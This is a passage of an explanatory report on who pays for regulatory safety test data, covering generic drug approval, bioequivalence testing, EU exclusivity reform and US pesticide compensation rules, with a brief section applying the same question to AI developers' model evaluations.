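# Sharing the cost of safety test data: what drug and chemical regulation offers as a precedent for AI

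## What problem arises when one company's safety tests can serve its competitors?

Governments generally do not let a company sell a new medicine or pesticide until it has given a regulator evidence that the product is acceptably safe. This rule is called an approval requirement. The company that first generates and submits the test data is the originator. Later, a second company, the follow-on applicant, often wants to sell the same substance, and the regulator already has the originator's data. Reliance means that the regulator uses those data, or the approval based on them, to approve the second company's product. The follow-on applicant does not need to see the data.

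Letting a company rely on a competitor's safety tests saves the cost of repeating them but leaves open who should pay for the original tests. Over the past half-century, US and EU lawmakers have settled that question in different ways for medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals. It also arises for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose safety work may serve later competitors.

### Why regulators want tests, and seldom want them twice

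A patient cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether a year of taking it will damage the liver, and the manufacturer has every reason to hope for the best. Regulators therefore ask for evidence. In the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the basic EU law on medicines, lawmakers named public health as the essential aim of the rules and expected an application to demonstrate that a product's benefits outweigh its potential risks. For pesticides, Congress made registration depend from 1972 on a showing of no "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", as Safir and Reagan (1984), in *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA*, recount. (FIFRA is the US pesticide statute.)

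Safety test results apply to a substance regardless of which company makes it. If one company's compound causes no tumors in rats, the same compound made to the same purity by another company will cause none either. The second company has to prove that its product is the same, which a generic drug maker does with a short comparative study. After that, repeating the full trials adds little to safety.

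Safety testing costs a great deal. *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law* (Reichman, 2009) cites a well-known estimate of $802 million per approved drug, in 2000 dollars. That figure includes failed candidates and the cost of capital, and clinical trials account for $467 million of it. Other estimates range widely, and those for drugs from public–private partnerships are much lower. Pesticide data cost less but are still expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court recorded a finding that Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted under the pesticide law.

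In practice, few follow-on applicants would pay such sums. Reichman points out that a generic manufacturer has no patent, so it cannot charge enough to recover the cost of the trials. Rius Sanjuan, Love and Weissman note in *Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (2006) that the trials can also take several years. When the law requires follow-on applicants to repeat the trials, there therefore tends to be no second product. In *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984), the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce counted about 150 off-patent drugs that still had no generic equivalent, because the law then offered generic manufacturers no shortened route to approval. The committee expected generic versions of drugs of that generation to save American consumers $920 million over twelve years.

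Repeating a trial also means giving some sick patients a placebo and withholding a treatment that doctors already know works. The House committee called this unethical, and Timmermans (2007), in *Monopolizing Clinical Trial Data*, doubts that an ethics review board would permit it for purely commercial reasons. The EU directive cites "reasons of public policy" against repeating tests on humans or animals "without over-riding cause".

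When Congress was rewriting the pesticide law in 1972, the Senate's agriculture committee defended repeat testing, arguing that a later company's own tests would "serve as a double check" on the originator's. That argument has some force, because a company that pays for its own trials has a motive to present the results favorably. Reichman cites the painkiller rofecoxib. In an internal analysis in April 2001, its maker, Merck, counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients taking the drug and 12 among 1,078 taking a placebo. The analysis that Merck sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that July used a different method, which gave 29 deaths against 17 and made the danger look smaller. But a competitor's repeat trial is an odd remedy, because the follow-on applicant also wants a favorable result, since a bad one would ruin its own product's chances too. An audit by the regulator or publication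 of the data would address the bias more directly, without requiring more patients to take a placebo.

### The originator's complaint

Suppose the regulator uses the first company's data for every company. The trial court in the Monsanto case thought this gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". Economists call enjoying a benefit without paying a share of its cost free riding. Test data are open to free riding because ten companies can use a study as easily as one.

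Free riding may do harm in two ways. A company that expects rivals to enter the market at once, with no testing costs to recover, may decide not to develop the product, or may develop it but test it less. An approval requirement limits the second harm, because the originator has to do the required tests whoever else benefits. But it can still cut testing beyond those requirements, such as a longer study or a trial of an old drug against a new disease. The Senate's agriculture committee had this in mind when it predicted that ownership of test data would encourage companies to spend what full testing requires. According to Reichman's summary, the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg has made a similar case for medicines, arguing that a period of protection prompts companies to run more and better trials than they otherwise would.

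Reichman thinks the incentive argument for protecting test data is usually overstated, but sound in enough cases that lawmakers cannot dismiss it. The originator already gains from its own tests, since it needs them to enter the market. Reichman also cites Ariel Katz's argument that drug companies should welcome the tests because a successful trial certifies to buyers that a medicine works.

### Three legal answers

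Lawmakers have tried three responses. Under free reliance, the regulator may use the originator's data for any later applicant, who pays nothing. Under data exclusivity, the regulator needs the originator's consent to do this until a fixed period ends, and a later applicant without that consent can wait or run its own tests. Under compensated reliance, a later applicant may rely on the data without the originator's consent if it pays.

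The US pesticide law, as Congress amended it in 1978, uses all three approaches. It gives the company that submits data on a new active ingredient ten years of exclusive use. Later applicants can use other data if they offer compensation during the first fifteen years after it was submitted, and they can use everything else without paying. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, relies mainly on compensated sharing.

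Data exclusivity rewards spending on tests, whether or not a patent exists. It differs from a patent, which rewards an invention and lets its owner stop others from making or selling the product. *Patent term extension and test data protection obligations* distinguishes two forms of data exclusivity. Under the stronger form, the regulator may not accept a follow-on application until the period ends, so the time needed for review lengthens the wait. The weaker form lets the regulator receive the application early but not approve it until the period ends.

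*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) helps to sort these answers. It separates two decisions that a legal system has to make. The first is who holds an entitlement, for instance whether a factory may pollute or its neighbors may forbid it. The second is how to protect the holder. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts, and the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Free reliance gives the originator no entitlement. Data exclusivity protects the originator's entitlement with a property rule for a limited time, and compensated reliance protects it with a liability rule.

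The second kind of protection, which lets a stranger take what is yours, can help when bargaining would block a sale that could benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a tract of land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million, to turn the land into a park. Everyone could gain, but the sale may fail because some owners hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million surplus and some residents pretend not to care about parks, hoping that others will pay. If the state sets the price and taxes the residents, the park gets built. But the state may set the wrong price, because an owner who says a parcel is worth $12,000 may be bluffing or may really value it that much.

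### One test, three companies

An example shows the effect of each answer. A test costs 100. Company A runs it, and companies B and C later enter with the same product, which sells for ten years. Before testing costs, a company earns 40 a year if it sells alone, 9 if it has one competitor, and 6 if it has two, because competition lowers the price. For simplicity, B and C are ready to enter as soon as A has its approval, there is no patent, and money next year is worth as much as money now.

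| Rule | Who pays for the test | Who waits | What the rule returns to A | A's net result | Net result for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reliance: each company must test | A pays 100; B and C decline to | B and C stay out for good | 340, from ten years alone | +300 | 0 |
| Free reliance | A pays 100 | Nobody | 0 | −40 | +60 each |
| Data exclusivity for five years | A pays 100 | B and C, for five years | 170, from five years alone | +130 | +30 each |
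| Compensated reliance in equal shares | Each pays 33.3 | Nobody | 66.7, from B and C | +26.7 | +26.7 each |

In the first row, a second company would spend 100 on its own test to earn at most 90, so no competitor enters and A keeps its monopoly to the end. Requiring competitors to repeat the test protects the originator better than exclusivity does.

Free reliance has the opposite defect. A can foresee a loss of 40, so it may never run the test, and then B and C gain nothing either. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that B and C enter the market at once. If A has a natural lead of two years, its loss of 40 becomes a profit of 28, so free reliance may do no damage where the lead is long. This supports the reply in *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* that an originator profits from being first on the market even without data exclusivity, which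 only delays the free ride.

Under data exclusivity, A recovers its costs from customers through five years of higher prices. The amount it collects depends on the size of the market, not the cost of the test. In a market half as large, A would collect 85 over the same five years, which is less than it spent. If the test had cost 10, A would still collect 170 in the original market.

A property rule would let B and C buy A's consent to enter early, but they could not offer enough. Admitting both would cost A 34 a year, and they would gain only 12 between them. The rest of the benefit would go to customers, who take no part in the bargaining. With test data, a sale can fail because the buyer is a rival, whereas the obstacle at Guidacres was the number of people bargaining. A liability rule removes the veto in both cases.

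Compensated reliance lets all three companies enter the market and each pay a third of the cost. If B arrives before C, B pays 50, and C's later payment of 33.3 is split equally between A and B. The hard part is setting the price. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues suggest dividing costs by share of world sales, which would charge a small entrant much less than an equal split. Accounting for failed products is harder still. Reichman reports that only about one in five compounds entering clinical trials wins approval. If A spent 100 on each of five products and four failed, it spent 500 to get one success. B and C, which choose their product after seeing which one succeeded, would still pay 33.3 each, leaving A to pay the other 433.3. A regulator can include failures in the price, but then it has to decide how many, and too high a price keeps B and C out of the market just as a ban would.

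### The same problem among AI developers

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. A leader is a developer that first reaches a given level of capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later. The same company can be a leader in writing software and a follower in biology. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. One evaluation might measure whether a model can help an amateur culture a dangerous virus, and another might measure whether it misleads users when telling the truth would mean failing a task. In a third, skilled people might try to get the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Safeguards include training the model to refuse such requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse.

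Leading AI companies encounter new hazards first, so they pay to work out how to test for them and what to do about a bad result. Followers can then use some of that work for free. They can run a published evaluation on their own model, skip tests that the leader found useless, or copy a safeguard that the leader described. If leaders test or publish less because of this, the originator's complaint applies to AI too.

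It is easy to confuse whether followers may rely on leaders' evidence with whether they must pay for it. The first question depends on whether a regulator can learn enough about a follower's product from tests of the leader's. This is fairly easy to answer for medicines, because two tablets can contain the same molecule. But two AI models with similar test scores have usually been trained differently and may fail in different places. The second question depends on incentives and fairness: whether leaders would do less safety work without the money, and whether the charge would shut followers out.

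Whether a follower may rely on a leader's safety tests is a separate question from whether it must pay the leader. A regulator could accept a leader's evidence for a follower's model without requiring payment, as regulators do for generic drugs once exclusivity has ended. It could also refuse reliance and make every developer test its own model. Followers would still save money by using the leaders' published methods. A legislature that wanted them to pay for that benefit could not copy the pesticide law, because that law requires payment when an applicant cites another company's data.

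## How does a generic drug win approval on another company's trials?

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a medicine that another company, the originator, already sells. In the United States and the European Union, a company that wants to sell a generic must show that its version matches the original and wait until a fixed period ends. The regulator then relies on the originator's trials to approve the generic. Before 1984, US law allowed this for only some drugs.

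### Copying a drug before 1984

Until 1962, a company seeking US approval for a new drug had to prove only that the drug was safe. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues explain that for a copy, it was usually enough that the original was already on the market. In 1962 Congress began to require proof of effectiveness too, and it made no separate provision for copies. A generic manufacturer therefore had to file a full new drug application with its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, even if its product was chemically identical to one the FDA had already approved.

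There were exceptions. If the FDA had approved the original before October 1962, the generic manufacturer had to show only bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the same active ingredient to the body at practically the same rate and to the same extent. The same rule applied to antibiotics, whenever they were approved. For other drugs, a company could file a "paper" application, which cited published studies in place of new trials.

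Paper applications had limited use because many drugs had no suitable published studies. Originators had a reason to keep their results private, since a competitor could use published data to win its own approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* (2017). The FDA also sometimes asked for further studies when experience with the original drug had raised new questions. A copy's chances of approval depended on when the FDA had approved the original and what its originator had chosen to publish, which have little to do with whether the copy is safe. This helps explain why about 150 off-patent drugs had no generic when the House committee counted them in 1984.

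### The bargain of 1984

The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act, opened the bioequivalence route to generic versions of drugs approved after 1962, through an abbreviated new drug application. It also let generic companies develop and test their copies while the original was still under patent. Earlier that year, in *Roche v Bolar*, a federal appeals court had held that such testing infringed the patent, so a generic company would have had to wait for the patent to expire before starting its tests.

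In return, originators received new periods of data exclusivity and longer patents to make up for some of the time they lost to testing and regulatory review. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues note that some accounts trace the exclusivity to a political bargain. The Act does not tie the length of the exclusivity periods to the cost of a drug's trials.

### What an abbreviated application contains

The generic company starts by naming an approved drug as its reference. It has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form (a tablet, for instance), and that patients take it by the same route. Inactive ingredients such as fillers and coatings can usually differ. The label has to match too, although the company can leave out a use that is still protected. The company also has to satisfy the FDA that its factory can make the drug consistently and to the required purity.

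The generic's maker then conducts a bioequivalence study. If the product passes, the FDA relies on its earlier finding that the reference drug is safe and effective. The FDA keeps the originator's unpublished trial data confidential throughout. After approval, the FDA can give the generic a code in the Orange Book, a public list, to mark it as equivalent to the original. The agency finalized its guidance on these codes in August 2026, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Therapeutic equivalence*.

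The procedure relies on the inference that if the same molecule reaches the bloodstream at the same speed and in the same amounts, it should have the same effects, good and bad. This inference is much weaker for a skin cream or an inhaler, because the drug acts before it reaches the blood. For such products the FDA asks for other comparisons, and sometimes for a trial in patients.

### The bioequivalence test

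In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original, with a break between them long enough for the drug to leave the body. Half take the generic first. Researchers draw blood at intervals after each dose to measure the drug's peak concentration and total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time. They then calculate the average ratio of the generic to the original for each measure.

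Because another group of volunteers would have given a slightly different ratio, the researchers also calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of values for the true ratio that fit the data. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125% on both measures. The limits are symmetric in the sense that 125% is the reciprocal of 80% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). At the lower limit the generic delivers four-fifths as much as the original, and at the upper limit the original delivers four-fifths as much as the generic.

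The ends of the interval are the measured ratio divided by a factor F and the measured ratio multiplied by F. In the simplest design,

F = e^(t × s × √(2/n)),

where n is the number of volunteers, s is a measure of how much one person's exposure varies from dose to dose (the standard deviation of its logarithm), and t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables. Suppose that 24 volunteers take part and exposure varies by about 20%, so that s is 0.198 and t is 1.717. Then F is 1.103. With 36 volunteers it falls to 1.082.

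| Volunteers | Measured ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 96% | 87.0% to 105.9% | Pass |
| 24 | 88% | 79.8% to 97.1% | Fail |
| 36 | 88% | 81.3% to 95.2% | Pass |

The product in the middle row fails even though its measured ratio of 88% is well inside the limits, because data from only 24 volunteers cannot rule out a true ratio just below 80%. With 12 more volunteers and the same average result, the product would pass.

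Under this design, uncertainty counts against the applicant. A small or careless study tends to fail, and a product whose true ratio on a given measure lies outside the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing on that measure. If the FDA instead asked only whether a study had found a statistically significant difference between the products, a company could pass by running a study too small to detect one.

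In practice, a generic that delivered 20% less of the drug than the original would almost never pass, though people sometimes take the limits to allow it. When FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 bioequivalence studies in 2009, they found that generics and originals differed on average by about 4% in both total exposure and peak concentration. The limits rest on a medical judgment that, for most drugs, a difference in exposure of less than 20% does not matter to patients. The FDA sets a stricter test for drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin, where a small change in dose can cause bleeding or a clot.

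### Products that differ in part

Some follow-on products deliberately differ from the original, such as a spray version of an injected drug or a once-daily version of a twice-daily tablet. The Hatch-Waxman Act provides for these products in section 505(b)(2) of the US drug law. The Congressional Research Service describes a 505(b)(2) application as a hybrid: it contains full reports of safety and effectiveness studies, but others conducted at least some of those studies, and the applicant relies on them without permission.

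Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is an example. Doctors had injected it for decades before the FDA approved Adapt Pharma's nasal spray, Narcan, in 2015. The company relied on the FDA's earlier findings about the injection and ran no new trials on people who had overdosed. It showed in healthy volunteers that the spray delivered at least as much naloxone to the blood as the injection did, in about the same time. It also had to study what was new about the spray, such as whether it irritated the nose. An applicant using this route tests what is different about its product and relies on older evidence for the rest. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues describe a similar procedure in EU law, called a hybrid application.

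### Biological medicines and the shrinking efficacy trial

Relying on another company's trials is harder to justify for biological medicines, such as antibodies and vaccines. Living cells produce many of them, and the molecules are so large and variable that two manufacturers' versions are never exactly alike. Even one manufacturer's batches differ slightly. Regulators therefore call a copy a biosimilar if it is highly similar to the original and has no clinically meaningful difference from it. The EU approved its first biosimilar in 2006, and the US Congress created an approval route for biosimilars in 2010.

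A biosimilar developer compares its molecule with the original in the laboratory, then compares the drug levels each produces in people's blood. Regulators have usually also asked for a comparative efficacy study, in which several hundred patients take one product or the other to see whether both work equally well. In draft guidance in October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping this study in many cases. It said these studies typically take one to three years, cost $24 million on average, and are less sensitive to differences than laboratory analysis.

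A trial in patients can be less sensitive than a laboratory test because an approved dose is often high enough to produce nearly the full effect. At that dose, a slightly weaker copy would help almost as many patients, and a trial of a few hundred people would miss the difference. A laboratory test of how tightly the molecule binds to its target could detect it quickly.

The FDA's draft would exempt a product from an efficacy trial only where the developer can purify and characterize both molecules well, scientists understand how the molecule's features relate to its clinical effect, and a blood-level study is informative. An injection into the eye may still need an efficacy trial, as a generic skin cream may, because little of the drug reaches the blood.

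The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had moved in the same direction in April 2025, with a draft paper proposing that strong laboratory and blood-level evidence could often make an efficacy trial unnecessary. An Da-ha (2026) reported in August on the South Korean news site Newsway that the FDA was moving to ask for these trials only where science required them. Developers had passed over many of the biologics that were losing patent protection, and the report predicted that lower barriers would bring more biosimilars to market. RAPS's *FDA official urges sponsors to use alternatives to clinical efficacy studies for biosimilars* reports that Sarah Yim, who heads the FDA's biosimilars office, has since said the agency is helping companies rely less on efficacy studies.

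Regulators also want cheaper medicines, which gives them a motive to require less evidence. But a biosimilar still has to be as close to the original as before. Regulators have less need to repeat the originator's kind of trial because improved laboratory methods let them measure similarity more directly. By late 2025 the FDA had also approved more than 70 biosimilars, and it could see that efficacy trials rarely added anything to the earlier comparisons.

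### How long the follow-on company waits

Proof of similarity is not enough while the originator's data exclusivity lasts. The main periods all run from the original product's approval.

| Original product | No follow-on application before | No follow-on sales before |
|---|---|---|
| US: new chemical entity | 5 years, or 4 with a patent challenge | The end of the FDA's review |
| US: approved drug with new clinical investigations | No bar on filing | 3 years, for the new use or form only |
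| US: biologic | 4 years | 12 years |
| EU: new medicine, rules until December 2028 | 8 years | 10 years, or 11 with an extension |
| EU: new medicine, rules from December 2028 | 8 years | 9 years, or up to 11 with extensions |

A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. For these drugs, the FDA's review of a generic adds to the five-year wait. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues put the average review at 18 months in 2006, making the total wait about six and a half years. Bills before Congress in 2017 would have let the FDA accept applications after three years and approve them after five, but they did not become law.

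A generic company can file after four years if it argues that the originator's patents are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. This lets generic companies contest weak patents early. The first company to file such a challenge can also get 180 days in which the FDA approves no other generic of that drug.

The three-year period rewards further research on a drug already in use, such as a trial that tests it against a second disease or supports selling it without a prescription. The FDA can review a generic application during this time but can grant only tentative approval until the period ends. To qualify, the originator must have conducted or sponsored a new study in humans that was essential to the approval. Bioavailability studies, which measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, don't count. The FDA takes "essential" to mean that no other available data could support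 the approval. A long safety study that confirms what doctors already believed would probably not qualify, although patients might benefit from it. The US rules therefore give companies little incentive to do the voluntary testing that free riding is most likely to discourage.

A competitor can still file a full application with its own trials during any of these periods, though the Congressional Research Service points out that many companies cannot afford to.

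Apixaban, a blood thinner that Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, shows how the exclusivity periods work. The FDA approved it in December 2012, after trials including one with 18,201 patients. From December 2016, four years after approval, generic companies could file applications challenging its patents, and more than twenty did. The five-year exclusivity ended in December 2017. In December 2019 the FDA approved the first two generics, from Micro Labs and Mylan, relying on the originators' trials.

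Neither went on sale. The originators had sued for patent infringement, and the courts upheld their patents in 2020 and 2021. Under those rulings and related settlements, generic apixaban is due to reach US pharmacies in April 2028, more than ten years after the data exclusivity ran out, so the exclusivity made no difference to when generics of this drug could be sold. Data exclusivity matters most where patents are weak, absent or close to expiry when the drug comes to market.

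### The European system and its reform

The European Union introduced data exclusivity in 1987. According to Rius Sanjuan and colleagues, it did so partly because some member states did not yet grant patents on medicines. The same law set up a common procedure for products "essentially similar" to an approved one. In 1998 the European Court of Justice defined such a product as one that has the same active ingredients in the same amounts, has the same pharmaceutical form, and is bioequivalent to the original. The court added that a product does not qualify if scientific knowledge makes it apparent that its safety or efficacy differs significantly from the original's. A company may therefore have to produce more evidence even if its product passes the bioequivalence test.

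Under the current rules, an originator has eight years of data protection, during which a generic company cannot rely on the originator's data in an application. Two years of market protection follow, during which the regulator can review and approve the generic but the company cannot sell it. The generic can therefore go on sale the day market protection ends, if no patent blocks it. The originator gets a third year of market protection if it wins approval for a new use with a significant clinical benefit.

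This system is about to change. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to cut data protection from eight years to six, and the European Parliament preferred seven and a half. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep eight, and it largely prevailed, as Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026) recounts. Parliament gave its final approval on November 25, 2026. The reform consists of Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. Both enter into force on December 23, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). (EPTRI is a European network for research on children's medicines.)

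Originators keep eight years of data protection, but the automatic period of market protection shrinks from two years to one. They can still reach the old maximum of eleven years, as The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reports, but they have to earn the last two. One extra year is available, as before, for a new use with a significant clinical benefit. Another goes to a medicine that meets an unmet medical need, or to one with a new active substance whose developer meets two of three conditions:

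- it tested the drug against a comparator chosen on the evidence and in line with EMA advice;
- it ran efficacy trials in more than one member state;
- it applied for approval in the EU first, or within 90 days of applying elsewhere.

A company can do without the comparator trial only if it can justify that one is not feasible.

A trial against an established treatment can show whether a new drug improves on what doctors already prescribe, which a trial against a placebo cannot. A flat period of protection rewards both kinds of trial equally. EU lawmakers have attached a year of protection to the more useful kind, and so have begun to use exclusivity to reward the quality of evidence as well as its existence. Their reform also grants four years of data protection for finding a new use for a known substance, subject to conditions on the evidence.

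Developers of certain new antibiotics can earn a voucher for one more year of protection, which they can apply to another product or sell to another company. HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026) notes that nobody can use it on a medicine with annual EU sales above €490 million in any of its first four years. The voucher would bring total protection to twelve years. It is one of the few measures that apply as soon as the law enters into force, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026).

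Other effects will take longer because the old periods still cover medicines already approved and any whose developers apply before the new rules take effect. A company that files in late December 2028 might win approval in late 2029, so the first generics to benefit from the shorter period will probably not appear until about 2038.

### What the follow-on company pays

A generic company pays for its own bioequivalence study, its factory and the regulator's fees, but it pays the originator nothing for the data. Neither the Hatch-Waxman Act nor EU medicines law sets a price for using the trials, even though the generic could not be approved without them. Once the originator's exclusivity ends, every later company can rely on the trials free of charge. Each still has to run its own bioequivalence study, because a study of one company's tablets cannot show how another company's tablets are absorbed.

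A generic company needs the originator's permission, which US law calls a right of reference, to start earlier. It has no right to enter sooner by paying a fair share of the trial costs. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues propose creating that right, modeled on US pesticide law.

This arrangement is simple for a regulator to run. The FDA only needs to know when it approved the original drug and which period applies. It does not have to audit the originator's costs, decide how many failed drugs to count, or divide a bill among competitors. The drawback is that the reward poorly matches the expense. Apixaban's trials enrolled many thousands of patients and earned the same five years that a new drug earns after trials in a few hundred.

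## How do US pesticide rules make later applicants pay for test data?

Unlike a generic drug company, a company that copies a pesticide in the United States may have to pay for the originator's test data as well as wait to use it. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) gives the originator a period of exclusive use and requires later applicants to offer payment. Congress left the amount to the companies and, if they cannot agree, to private arbitrators. Under the first award made by the present rules, a follow-on applicant was expected to pay about $15 million for tests that had cost $2.9 million.

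### How Congress arrived at payment

Before 1972, FIFRA had no rule on whether the government could use one company's data to register another company's product. Officials seem to have done so, and the industry called the results "me too" registrations, but it is unclear how often this happened. According to the partial dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto* decision, the trial court found only two competing products that officials had registered using Monsanto's data before October 1972, and Monsanto learned of both registrations only afterward.

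In 1972 two Senate committees disagreed over whether later applicants could rely on another company's pesticide test data, according to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coll, 1986). The agriculture committee wanted the company that produced the data (the originator) to have exclusive use of it with no time limit. The commerce committee wanted free use, because it thought exclusivity would keep out competitors more effectively than a patent and would divert research money into duplicate tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over pesticide regulation in 1970, also opposed exclusivity. Under the compromise, EPA could use an originator's data for a later applicant that offered "reasonable compensation". If the two companies could not agree on an amount, EPA would set it. Only the originator could appeal, and the court could not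 reduce the amount.

Under the compromise, EPA still needed the originator's consent to use anything that counted as a trade secret. The agency took this to mean formulas and manufacturing processes, but originators claimed their health and safety studies too, and several courts agreed. An originator could therefore mark its studies as secret and regain the veto that Congress had just refused it. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a 1977 Senate report that the Supreme Court later quoted in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985). Congress had also neglected to say when the payment rule took effect, so companies went to court over studies already in EPA's files. A 1975 amendment limited the rule to data submitted after December 31, 1969.

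The 1978 amendments ended the trade-secret exception for health, safety and environmental data and relieved EPA of setting prices for its use. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, had told Congress that EPA lacked the expertise and was "uncomfortable in the role of judge". Representatives of the large manufacturers proposed arbitration instead, in talks with the smaller companies that wanted to use the manufacturers' data.

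Originators also won a period of exclusive use. Their trade association had asked for twelve years. The association of formulators, companies that mix active ingredients into finished products, at first opposed any exclusivity. It then accepted ten years in return for a duty to share the cost of "defensive data", the further tests EPA requires to keep an existing pesticide registered. The final law was more generous to originators than both the bill the House had passed, which gave five years of exclusivity and five of compensation, and the Senate committee's preferred version, which gave seven years of compensation and no exclusivity.

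Senator Patrick Leahy defended the result by arguing that exclusivity would mostly cover chemicals that could be patented anyway, and for a shorter time than a patent lasts. This understated how much ten years of exclusivity could matter, because a company that patented a chemical early might have little or no patent life left when it began selling the product. Patents then ran for seventeen years, and the trial court in the Monsanto case found that developing a pesticide can take fourteen to twenty-two years.

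### Ten years from registration, fifteen from submission

Section 3(c)(1)(F) of FIFRA (*Registration of pesticides* in the U.S. Code) contains the current rules. It gives the originator exclusive use of certain data, which means EPA cannot consider them for another applicant without the originator's written permission until ten years after the first registration. Exclusive use covers pesticides whose active ingredient EPA first registered after September 30, 1978. It applies to the data supporting the original registration and to data that support only a new use, such as spraying a second crop. Data for a new use are protected only for the remainder of the original ten years.

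The originator can earn up to three more years of exclusivity by registering the pesticide for minor uses, such as crops that few farmers grow. It gains one year for every three minor uses that EPA registers within the first seven years of exclusivity. Each use must also qualify as useful, for example because farmers lack enough effective alternatives or the existing ones pose greater risks. The originator loses the extra time if it withdraws those uses or does not market the product for them. Congress used exclusivity to reward testing that sales alone might not justify, much as the new EU medicines law does with its extra year for better trials.

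A separate compensation period lasts fifteen years from the date the originator submits a study. During that period, EPA can consider the study for another applicant only if that applicant has offered to pay. This rule covers studies that never had exclusivity, including defensive data, and studies whose exclusivity has ended. After both the exclusivity and compensation periods end, anyone may rely on the study without paying.

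Suppose a company submits its first tests of a new weedkiller on March 1, 2010, EPA registers the product exactly three years later, and the company earns no extension for minor uses.

| Study | Submitted | Originator can refuse until | Applicant must offer to pay until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety tests | March 1, 2010 | March 1, 2023 | March 1, 2025 |
| Tests for a second crop | March 1, 2017 | March 1, 2023 | March 1, 2032 |
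| Defensive data that EPA demands | March 1, 2020 | No right to refuse | March 1, 2035 |

The right to payment lasts exactly five years after exclusive use ends only if EPA registers a pesticide on the day it receives the data. In the example, the right lasts two years after exclusivity ends for the original tests and nine years for the second crop. Some accounts, including a 1983 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Union Carbide v. Ruckelshaus*, describe the rule as ten years of exclusive use followed by five years of compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Monsanto*, also loosely counted the ten years from submission rather than registration.

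The fifteen-year period can also end before exclusivity does. If EPA had taken six years to register the weedkiller, exclusivity would have lasted until 2026, but the fifteen years would have run out in 2025. The original tests would have gone straight from exclusive to free to use.

An originator that keeps testing can still claim payment for its newer studies after the old ones have become free to use. FIFRA thus gives companies much more reason than US medicines law does to keep testing a product already on sale. As with drugs, a study's cost does not affect how long it is protected, but under FIFRA it can affect how much later applicants pay.

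### From the offer to the award

An applicant must first decide whose studies to use, and EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* describes two methods. Under "cite-all", the applicant relies on every relevant study in EPA's files and makes a general offer to pay the companies with rights in them. Under the selective method, it meets each test requirement separately, by submitting its own study, citing an existing one or, in some cases, showing that nobody has submitted such a study. The selective method takes more work, but it gives the applicant some control over what it pays, since it can run the cheap tests itself and cite only the expensive ones. In 1979 EPA tried to make all applicants cite everything, even if they had adequate data of their own. A federal court rejected this in 1983 because FIFRA gave applicants a choice.

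Either way, the applicant must have the originator's permission to use any data still under exclusive use. For other data within the fifteen-year period, it needs only to offer to pay the originator and certify to EPA that it has made the offer, which need not name a sum. The law firm Taft warns in *Think Before You Cite* that when an applicant cites the data, it may not know how much the originator will demand or how much it will finally owe.

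The companies then have ninety days from delivery of the offer to agree on a price or on a procedure for reaching one. If they do not, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, an agency best known for settling labor disputes, to appoint an arbitrator. They split the arbitrator's fee equally. The decision is final, and a court can review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct by a party or the arbitrator.

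Either side is penalized if it refuses to negotiate or arbitrate, or ignores the outcome. An originator forfeits its payment from that applicant. If the applicant is at fault, EPA must deny its application or cancel its registration, after fifteen days' notice but without a hearing. The applicant faces the greater penalty because it could lose a whole product, while the originator can still charge the next applicant.

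The U.S. Code forbids EPA to delay a registration while the companies argue about compensation. Griffin, for example, relied on data from the Danish company Cheminova to register the insecticide malathion, and began selling it in 1998. The companies did not agree on a price, and their arbitration took about eighteen months. If Cheminova could have held up the registration until it liked the offer, it would in practice have had a veto. The drawback of the rule is that Griffin had to enter the market without knowing how much it would owe.

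### How much should the follow-on applicant pay?

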